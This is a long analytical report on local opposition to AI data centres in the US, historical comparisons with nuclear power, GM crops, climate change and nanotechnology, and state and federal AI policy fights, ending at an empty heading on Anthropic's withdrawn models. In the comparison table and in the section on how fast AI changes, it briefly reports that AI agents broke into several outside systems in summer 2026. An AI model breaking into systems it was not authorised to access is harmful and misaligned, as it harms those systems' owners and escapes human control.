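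Howell Township in Michigan has about 8,000 people, and its planning meetings normally draw about three. In September 2025, hundreds came to one to oppose a billion-dollar data centre, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Over a hundred spoke, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. If most of the speakers were local, more than 1% of the township's residents spoke. The San Francisco march of March 2026 drew nearly 200 people from a far larger population.

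Neighbours also know one another already, whereas PauseAI has to find sympathisers scattered across a country. An organiser in Howell described a crowd that ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers. Local groups learn from other towns too. *Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (Adhikari, 2026) analysed 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centres in local government meetings and found residents in different places citing the same cases, though often in different versions.

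Residents can also win. According to Spotlight PA (2026), a project that faces local opposition has roughly a 50% chance of being cancelled. Some of those projects might have failed anyway, since developers often explore more sites than they need. But people deciding whether to attend a meeting will mostly notice that other towns have won.

*Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings. Data centres came up in under 1% of meetings in early 2023 and in nearly 10% from March 2026. An AI model classified about 10,000 passages by topic, speaker and tone. Positive passages outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative passages led by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking. People who attend hearings are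 usually angrier than those who stay at home, so this gap overstates how far officials differ from residents in general.

### Votes, moratoria and cancelled projects

In the November ballot measures, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that voters in Ohio alone approved 21 restrictions. Citizens, not elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures, so they were probably concentrated in places where opposition was already strong. The results don't show that 40 out of 41 randomly chosen American towns would vote the same way.

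Many of the measures were also narrower than a ban. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that the most common measure was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but excludes the giant campuses that AI companies want. Some temporary bans last only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a stricter measure in Kansas, a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse.

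Campaigners have had more trouble with governors than with legislatures. Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, while conceding that a moratorium would be "appropriate", according to MultiState (2026). New York's legislature passed a moratorium in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not immediately sign it and ordered a one-year pause that campaigners consider weaker, according to Savage Minds' *Data Centres Are Everywhere*. But in Texas, the Republican governor Greg Abbott froze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state had audited them, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). TechRadar's *The AI data center boom is facing a powerful backlash* (2026) counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned construction.

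It is hard to say how much construction local opposition has prevented. Fortune (2026) reports that local and state opposition blocked or delayed 20 proposals worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, two-thirds of the projects that one monitoring group was tracking. But *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (Tom's Hardware) reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027.

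These figures are compatible if residents often defeat a project before their council bans anything, and if many bans cover places where nobody had planned to build. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, and a company that loses in one county can apply in another. Local opponents have therefore been much better at stopping individual data centres than at slowing the growth of AI.

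### Opposition by party

American opinion turned against data centres quickly. In Heatmap's polls, opposition to a local data centre rose from 42% in late summer 2025 to 51% in February 2026 and 71% in May, according to NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*. Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* put it at 75% by August. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives a lower figure for November, but it comes from a different pollster, so it can't establish whether opposition fell after the election.

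Politicians have good reason to notice local opposition to data centres. In a Pew Research Center poll, 61% of registered voters said they dislike leaders who support building data centres near them, while 8% said they like such leaders. The table shows the results of this poll and two others by party.

| Poll | Response | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2026 | Strongly oppose a local AI data centre | 56% | 48% | 39% |
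| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Oppose a new data centre in their community | 85% | 76% | 55% |
| Pew, October 2026 | Dislike leaders who support one nearby | 75% | not reported | 44% |
| Pew, October 2026 | Like leaders who support one nearby | 5% | not reported | 14% |

The first row comes from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and the second from Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. Pew grouped voters by the party whose candidate they supported.

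Most Republicans also oppose local data centres, but many do not hold it against politicians who support them. In Pew's poll, 42% of Republican supporters neither liked nor disliked a leader who backed one, and 26% disliked such a leader "a lot", compared with 58% of Democratic supporters. A Republican candidate could support a data centre with less risk than a Democrat. This advantage may not hold in places where a project is planned, because local Republicans can be firmly opposed. Dawn Vogel, a Republican county supervisor who backed a moratorium despite Trump's support for building, told TechRadar that the question was the best use of land and natural resources.

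### The case for building

Advocates of building data centres say most complaints about them are wrong. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) argues that data centres produce little noise, pollution or traffic and use about as much water as an office building. It also finds little evidence that they have raised household electricity bills. A large new customer can raise prices if everyone has to pay for the power lines it needs, or lower them if its payments help cover the grid's existing costs.

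Advocates of data centres have a stronger case on water than on utility bills. Understanding AI agrees that fears about water are exaggerated but says that utilities sometimes pass the cost of new infrastructure on to all their customers. The validity of complaints about pollution depends on the site. The blogger Andy Masley thinks many popular claims about data centres don't withstand even mild scrutiny, but he considers air pollution from Elon Musk's site in Memphis one of the biggest real problems any data centre has caused.

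The economic argument for data centres is that they bring investment, tax revenue and construction jobs. Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* points out that the electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, welcomes the construction. But few of the jobs last once the building is finished. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several of the council members who had approved a project that promised 150 jobs.

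Clear cases of residents voting to accept a data centre are rare. The industry's one victory in November was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres. This shows that they were content with the existing rules, but not that they approved of a particular data centre. In Utah, officials approved the 40,000-acre Stratos project beside the Great Salt Lake despite protests. Its backer, Kevin O'Leary, then agreed to cut it roughly in half and return excess water to the lake.

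Money might win over more people to local data centres. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 Americans and asked those who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% wanted more than $1 million or refused any amount. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, which could be affordable for a project worth several billion dollars. People may well respond differently to a real offer from a company.

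### Whether opponents are worried about AI

When Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI itself. The range is wide because Gallup listed negative views of AI separately from specific concerns about it, and the same person could have given both answers.

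Masley concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centres and what people believe about them after years of alarming news coverage. Americans like Amazon and Google, and they object far less to Amazon's warehouses than to data centres. Their general concern about AI has also hardly changed since 2023, so it can't easily explain why opposition to data centres rose so fast.

Zvi argues in *The American people really hate data centers* that people oppose these buildings because they dislike and distrust AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and that they cite water use as a reason only afterwards. His best evidence is that data centres have become less popular than coal plants, which do much more harm to their neighbours. Gallup likewise found that 71% of respondents would oppose a local data centre, while only 53% would oppose a nuclear plant. If Zvi is right, telling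 opponents that a data centre uses little water would change few minds.

The reasons people give at public meetings can't show whether worries about AI drive local opposition. A planning board normally has to decide on grounds such as land use and noise, so a resident who fears superintelligence has good reason to talk about noise instead. Rauh and colleagues also had no category for worries about AI itself, so their list of topics can't show how often speakers raised them. Gallup's respondents had no such reason to hide a fear of AI, but most still did not mention it.

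The Virginia survey helps to reconcile the two views. It listed five possible influences, including AI development, and nearly 80% of opponents said all five had affected their judgement. In answers to an open question, the most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". AI therefore seems to make many people more suspicious of data centres without being their main concern.

Fear of extinction probably explains only a small part of the opposition to data centres. Zvi, who worries about extinction and wants the public to care more about it, thinks it contributes only a little. The $10,000 median also suggests that most opponents are concerned about local harms for which they could be compensated, since someone who thought a data centre would help cause human extinction would be unlikely to accept a tax rebate.

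### Whether the two movements can help each other

Some national campaigners have combined opposition to data centres with calls for AI safety rules. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Their proposal uses the unpopularity of data centres to demand regulation of AI models. The bill (*AI Data Center Moratorium*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the later statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

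Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has moved in the same direction. In June it organised a letter from more than 520 organisations calling for a national moratorium on AI data centres (Food & Water Watch, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Ten days after the midterms, two of its writers called for a halt to advanced AI itself, which they described as a threat to the economy, democracy and the planet (Schlosberg and Jones, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, 2026). This is good evidence that a leading data-centre group now shares some of the safety campaigners' demands, but weak evidence about the views of residents who joined to protect their water supply.

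Safety advocates disagree about whether to support local opposition to data centres in return. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that they help with local bans in exchange for a clause against untested frontier models. The clause might not survive in court, but it would make people think about what an untested model is. A commenter objected that a local ban solves a local problem by moving the data centre elsewhere, which does not reduce a global danger.

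*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, also on LessWrong, makes a political objection. It estimates that a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only months, because companies would keep using their existing data centres. It also argues that the public could associate AI safety with weak claims about water and with the left, which would make later regulation harder to pass. Zvi adds that construction might move to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where American regulators would have less control over it. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut that leaves the harder work of democratic oversight undone.

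Local opponents have so far shown little sign of moving into safety campaigning in large numbers. If they were, American safety protests should have grown in autumn 2026, when the data-centre campaigns were at their height, but the September march in San Francisco was tiny. Safety groups may not have invited local opponents, since most of the local campaigns are far from San Francisco and Spotlight PA counts more than 800 groups in 49 states. Interviewing residents a year after they defeated a project would show whether they had started campaigning on AI or stopped campaigning.

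The alliance could also weaken if developers learn to bargain with local opponents. A company that guaranteed electricity prices, reduced the noise and paid its neighbours might satisfy many of them without changing the models it trains.

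## How nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change were contested

In the 1970s, local opponents of nuclear plants helped start movements that changed energy policy in several western European countries. In the late 1990s, much smaller protests helped keep most genetically modified (GM) crops out of European fields. Climate campaigners have since held some of the largest protests in history, with less certain results. In these disputes, the effect of a protest depended less on its size than on whether politicians were already divided and whether somebody had the power to refuse.

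### Nuclear power

American opinion began turning slowly against nuclear power before any famous accident. Supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Harris poll. By October 1978 the ratio was two to one, and 56% of Americans opposed a plant in their own community, according to Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*. In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although little radiation escaped. Supporters of building more plants led by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point just after, but their lead had recovered to 12 points by January 1980. As with AI, the results depended heavily on how the question was worded, and opposition could shift by 40 points depending on how much reassurance about safety the question contained.

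It is harder to establish how the much worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, affected American opinion in April 1986 and afterwards. Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argues that it turned ambivalence into firm opposition. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that 62% then opposed more plants, the first time a majority had done so. Yet IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* attributes to Rosa an analysis of 26 years of polls which found that Chernobyl had little effect and that much of the shift coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Gallup found that opposition to a local plant rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979 and 73% in June 1986. There was no reading between 1979 and 1986, so the later rise could have come at any time in those seven years.

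Protests at construction sites had already made nuclear power a national issue. On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, and police arrested 1,414 of them, according to HISTORY.com's *Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site*. Their group, the Clamshell Alliance, drew on the example of Wyhl, a German village where protesters had occupied a reactor site in 1975. The alliance then became a model for other American campaigns, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*.

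American leaders had promised as many as 1,000 reactors by the end of the twentieth century. The anti-nuclear movement probably had less to do with stopping them than Tom Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, suggests when he gives it much of the credit in The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017). Rosa notes that nobody had ordered a US reactor since 1978, so orders stopped before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs had soared. At Seabrook, the owners cancelled one reactor but finished the other, which is still running.

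Chernobyl is a better test of whether events trigger protest, because the same radioactive cloud crossed European countries with very different politics. Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* used newspaper reports to count anti-nuclear protests in four of them. Protest surged in West Germany and grew somewhat in Switzerland, but hardly anyone protested in France or the Netherlands. At one bridge over the Rhine, officials on the German side forbade children to play on the grass and lettuces were left in the ground, while the French authorities across the river declared very similar lettuces harmless.

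In West Germany, 80,000 people had already demonstrated against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had been against the plant since 1984. In France, the Socialists had taken power in 1981 and continued the nuclear programme almost unaltered, so opponents had no major party to turn to. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its decision on two new nuclear plants, and only a few dozen people then turned up to the rallies there.

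The table compares the four countries. Its second column gives nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 as a percentage of the share planned in 1974. The opinion columns give opponents' lead over supporters in percentage points.

| Country | Plan achieved by 1988 | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Protesters per million people, 1975–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 103% | 2 | −3 | 9,000 |
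| Switzerland | 84% | −2 | 10 | 24,000 |
| West Germany | 72% | 11 | 19 | 26,000 |
| Netherlands | 11% | 26 | 27 | 15,000 |

Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that partial success keeps a movement going. German and Swiss campaigners won often enough to stay hopeful, while the French lost almost everywhere and the Dutch soon had only two existing plants left to fight. They also think the movements' success affected public opinion more than the reverse. In France, opponents slightly outnumbered supporters in 1978 but fell behind as the reactors were built, perhaps because people stop seeing something as a problem once they believe they can't change it. If that is right, public worry about AI could fade simply because nobody manages to slow AI's development. The finding about protest rests on only four countries, and the Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

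Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examines 18 countries before Chernobyl and is better evidence about policy. Kolb objects that the 1974 plans predate many countries' expansion after the oil crisis, and instead counts the reactors that each country planned and then dropped or closed. The strength of a country's anti-nuclear movement was not significantly related to how much of its programme was dropped or closed. Conflict over nuclear power within and between political parties was related to it, as was public hostility, though less strongly. Parties in government tended to support nuclear power and those in opposition were more critical, so the division did not fall neatly between left and right.

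Anti-nuclear movements did best in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no nuclear plants yet, so their governments could abandon nuclear power without writing off a large investment. Protest may still have mattered by helping to split the parties in the first place, a possibility that Kolb's correlations cannot rule out.

The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 had similarly uneven effects. GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011) compared polls from 2005 and the summer after the accident. Opposition to new reactors rose by 17 points in both Germany (to 90%) and France (to 83%), while support for them rose slightly in Britain and barely changed in the United States. Despite the equal rise in opposition, Germany and France adopted opposite policies. Germany decided to close all its reactors and shut the last three in April 2023. France kept its reactors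 and now wants six more, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Mini-AKW, große Hoffnungen*.

German parties had been fighting over a nuclear phase-out for a decade, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. This fits the conclusions of *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales et al., 2018), a study of 12 democracies. It suggests that an accident is more likely to mobilise people when campaigners are already organised and can link it to an existing debate. Policy is more likely to change if the public and major political allies also agree with the campaigners. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff et al., 2018) puts more weight on national memory, including how each country had reacted to Chernobyl. National memory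 predicts reactions to Fukushima better than distance from Japan does, but it doesn't explain why countries reacted differently to Chernobyl.

Even the clearest victories can be reversed. Swiss voters backed a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017, but parliament voted to lift it in June 2026 (Dönmez, 2026, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*). By October, left-wing and centrist parties had submitted more than 131,800 signatures to defend the ban (Le News, 2026, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*). In the United States, the share of people who want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power rose from 39% in 2021 to 46% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026, *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*).

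### Genetically modified crops

GM crops began arriving in Europe in 1996, when few people there had thought about them. In March of that year, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither event involved GM crops, but BSE had damaged trust in official assurances about food, and campaigners were ready to use the new public mood. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

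The campaign against GM crops did not need large crowds. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit, but campaigners put most of their pressure on supermarkets, which had little reason to resist. The benefits of GM soya went mainly to farmers and seed companies, so supermarkets lost almost nothing by dropping it and risked losing customers if they kept it. Big European chains began removing GM ingredients in March 1998, starting with the British frozen-food chain Iceland. British shoppers had earlier been willing to buy GM food, and a cheaper tomato purée clearly labelled as genetically modified had sold well from 1996 until the controversy grew.

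European elites were divided over GM crops. Many scientists and the European Commission thought approved crops were safe, but several national governments included Green ministers or faced hostile voters. Opponents came from both left and right, and included farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations as well as environmentalists. National governments had a say in EU approvals, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU authorised no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004, although it never passed a law imposing a moratorium. In 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

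Campaigners against GM crops had fewer opportunities in the United States than in Europe. Federal regulators decided in 1992 that GM food needed no special label, so shoppers could not easily avoid it, and by 1999 roughly half of American soybeans were genetically modified. No state could block a federal approval the way a few European governments could block an EU one. The United States also had no food scandal like BSE, and George Gaskell and colleagues (1999) found that Americans trusted their regulators more than Europeans did.

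Targeting buyers still worked in the United States where a few companies dominated a market. Monsanto withdrew its GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other large buyers turned against it. Persuading millions of voters was harder, and in 2012 Californians narrowly rejected mandatory labels on GM food after opponents had spent more than $40 million.

### Climate change

Climate scientists reached the kind of agreement that AI researchers have not. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel to study climate change. By 1995 the panel had found a discernible human influence on the climate.

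American politicians did not at first divide neatly by party over climate change. In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new emissions limits or would seriously harm the American economy. That year, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. In 2008 Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright reported that about three-quarters of Democrats now thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. The science had become firmer over those years, so scientific doubt cannot explain the split. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws in 2025 may be just as poor a guide to how the parties will behave a decade later.

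Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks promoted doubt about climate science, and the leaders of the two parties moved apart on the issue. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) tracked American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. Signals from politicians and the state of the economy affected concern most. Scientific information had little effect and extreme weather had no detectable effect, much as Zaller's model would predict. The partisan split now extends to particular technologies. Gallup found in March 2026 that 81% of Democrats but 22% of Republicans wanted more emphasis on wind power, a gap of 59 points, compared with 10 points on nuclear power.

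Mass protest over climate change came decades after the scientific warnings. Organisers counted about 400,000 people at a march in New York in 2014. Greta Thunberg, a Swedish schoolgirl, began a strike outside her country's parliament in August 2018, and 13 months later organisers claimed more than 6 million participants in a week of strikes around the world. School strikes were easy to copy and needed little money, which may help explain their spread. The danger itself explains the timing poorly, because it had been growing all along.

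Local danger doesn't reliably mobilise people either. In the Extinction Rebellion trial described by Shreedhar and colleagues, advertisements invited people to register interest in a local talk. People in Cardiff responded less than people in Birmingham, despite Cardiff's higher flood risk. The researchers could not measure attendance from either city.

The effect of climate protest on policy is disputed. Britain set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 in June 2019, two months after Extinction Rebellion blocked parts of central London. But ministers had asked their advisers about such a target in October 2018, about two weeks before the group's public launch, so the protests may have made the law easier to pass but did not put it on the agenda. Evidence is stronger from Germany, where Marc Fabel and colleagues (2022) found that the Greens gained more votes in places where more people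 had joined the school strikes.

People also protested against climate policy. France abandoned a fuel tax rise in December 2018 after demonstrations by the "yellow vests", many of whom depended on their cars. The largest US climate law relied mainly on subsidies. It passed in 2022 without any Republican votes, and a Republican Congress cut many of the subsidies in 2025. Local campaigns can help stop an oil pipeline, but they can also stop the wind farms and power lines that would replace the oil.

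### Nanotechnology

Opposition to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, never grew as large as many scientists and officials feared after the GM dispute, despite several possible triggers. Writers had imagined tiny self-copying machines turning the world into "grey goo", and the campaign organisation ETC Group called for a moratorium in the early 2000s. In 2006 about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a spray called Magic Nano. Tests later found no nanoparticles in it, but the scare could still have fed opposition, as BSE had fed opposition to GM crops despite being unrelated to them.

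Protesters disrupted public debates on nanotechnology in France in 2009 and 2010, but no broad movement followed. Terre Satterfield and colleagues (2009) combined 22 surveys and found that about half of respondents knew nothing about nanotechnology, and that those who expected more benefit than harm outnumbered the pessimists three to one. People encountered nanotechnology as an ingredient in sunscreen and sports equipment, so campaigners had no obvious building, company or decision to oppose.

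### How AI compares

| | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Climate change | Nanotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered action | Plans for local plants, then accidents in some countries | Imports, after a food scandal | School strikes, decades after the first warnings | Little did | Data centres, then AI break-ins and a resignation |
| Whether elites agreed | No, but the split varied by country | No | Scientists did, politicians did not | Mostly | No |
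| Whether parties took sides | In some countries, often by who was in government | Greens did, others varied | Yes, especially in the US | No | Partly in the US, little in Europe |
| What people could do near home | Oppose a plant | Shop elsewhere, press supermarkets | Oppose a pipeline or a wind farm | Very little | Oppose a data centre |
| What changed | Programmes shrank in some countries and grew in others | Few new crops, stricter rules | New laws, some later reversed | Mostly adjustments to existing rules | Many local limits on building |

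Lundgren and Tallberg liken public responses to AI to responses to nuclear energy, where preferences are sensitive to perceived risks and prominent events. If the comparison holds, an AI disaster might have as little effect as Chernobyl had in France and the Netherlands, at least in a country where the parties agreed about AI or campaigners were not organised.

The GM comparison fails mainly because hundreds of millions of people already use AI. European shoppers gave up almost nothing when supermarkets dropped GM soya, but people who rely on chatbots for work or company would lose something if they stopped, which makes AI more like petrol in that respect. A ban on training more powerful models would be easier to accept, because people could keep the models they have. A ban on superintelligence, which does not exist yet, might resemble Denmark's decision to do without nuclear power, except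 that companies have already spent enormous sums trying to build superintelligence.

The heads of AI companies also warn the public about their own technology, whereas Monsanto and the nuclear industry said that their products were safe. Campaigners could win by discrediting those assurances, but it is harder for them to expose a danger that the companies' own leaders announce. The nearest precedent for such warnings came in 1974, when leading molecular biologists, whose work made GM crops possible, called for a voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments. Most of the work resumed within about two years under safety guidelines that scientists had helped to write. But the pause covered only a few kinds of experiment by a small research community, with much less money at stake than in AI.

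AI changes much faster than any of these technologies did. Seabrook's opponents had more than a decade to fight one design on one site, whereas an AI company may replace a model before a campaign against it has properly begun. Rapid change also makes incidents more frequent. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were spread over 32 years, while AI agents broke into several outside systems in the summer of 2026. The nuclear record cannot show whether frequent smaller incidents would keep people mobilised or get them used to the danger.

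Nuclear power and GM crops are also poor guides to what one country can achieve alone on AI. Denmark could keep out nuclear reactors, and European governments could keep out GM crops, whatever other countries did. A country that stopped training frontier models would still be exposed to the risks from models built elsewhere. Climate campaigners face the same difficulty. They have won laws in many countries, yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are well over 50% higher than in 1990.

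## What public pressure has changed in policy so far

Public pressure has probably helped stop the US Congress from overriding state AI laws, but by early December 2026 it had not produced a federal law on frontier model safety. One of the toughest steps any government has taken against a frontier company was forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. That happened before the autumn's alarm and seems to have had little to do with it.

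### Quiet politics

Companies usually get the rules they want when few voters are paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls this quiet politics. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries, whichever party governed. He attributes this to managers' lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, and gives campaign donations much less weight. Legislators and reporters defer to managers because managers know the subject, and governments often put managers on the committees that draft the rules.

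Business's advantage shrinks once voters care about an issue. Culpepper (2010) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Politicians start to see votes in the issue, and reporters find it worth learning the details. Corporate scandals can quickly make voters care. In an interview (Gultasli, *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*), Culpepper gives the example of American food hygiene. About 200 proposed laws failed between 1880 and 1900, but regulation followed in 1906 after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the meatpacking industry.

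If the theory applies to AI, companies should have won most of the policy fights that drew little public attention and lost more often as AI became prominent in 2026. Disagreement among AI companies complicates this prediction. Anthropic has financed groups that want stricter rules, while OpenAI's president has financed their opponents. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts that governments can play divided companies off against one another, so an apparent industry defeat is not necessarily a victory for the public.

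### The fight over state laws

The proposed ban on state AI laws could easily have survived, even though the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, had agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that would have shortened the ban from ten years to five and exempted some laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn then backed out and joined a Democrat in proposing to remove the ban altogether. The Senate voted after 4 a.m., and even Cruz voted for removal, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Many of the 99 senators probably voted for removal because they could see the ban was going to fail.

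State officials, who stood to lose powers, did the most to defeat the AI moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with think tanks on the left and right. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to senators, and Nashville's country music industry wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI voice copying. The wider public probably mattered mainly because politicians expected it to object to anything that left children unprotected.

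This fits poorly with Culpepper's theory, since technology companies lost while AI was still a minor issue for most voters. But attorneys general have their own lawyers, so they don't need to defer to a company's, and the music industry opposed the technology companies.

Supporters of the ban tried again that December, through the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that a coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, had apparently failed to add an override of state laws to the bill. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, attributes the outcome to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions, but this account comes from a campaign group on the winning side.

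Trump then acted without Congress, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* describes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

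Even so, the administration got some of what it wanted. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025.

The theory of constraining dissensus predicts the change of venue, but Congress's failure to pass an override is weaker evidence than it seems, because Congress passes very little AI legislation of any kind. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says one recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills and passed none. The tax bill of July 2025 and the defence bill that December are better tests, because both were almost certain to pass and opponents still kept the override out of them.

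### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. San Francisco Public Press reported that the sponsor, Scott Wiener, had softened SB 53 after technology lobbyists complained about early drafts.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have made developers of powerful models write safety plans and report incidents. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the text with wording almost identical to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) described this as a complete rewrite at the urging of AI developers, though legislative leaders won back some of what she had removed. Hochul told the public that she cared about protecting them from AI and that the federal government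 did not. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the match with California's law.

Lobbying explains the content of both laws better than public pressure does, but public pressure may help explain why the laws exist at all, and why a governor wanted credit for one of them just after weakening it.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The state's House of Representatives passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. But according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the auditors check whether a company is following its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

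New York and Illinois are the nearest thing to a test of quiet politics on AI. They passed similar laws about seven months apart, and public opinion on AI hardened in between. Companies got the earlier law weakened, while the later one was stricter than the laws it copied. That fits the theory, but there are only two cases, with different governors and legislatures. Companies also had less reason to fight the later law because they already had to comply with two similar ones.

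The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that, together with California's law, they amount to a national framework even without action by Congress. Developers can't easily write a separate safety plan for each state, so pressure on a few state legislatures can affect every American user. This also gives companies a strong reason to want a single federal law, especially a mild one.

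### The models that Anthropic withdrew

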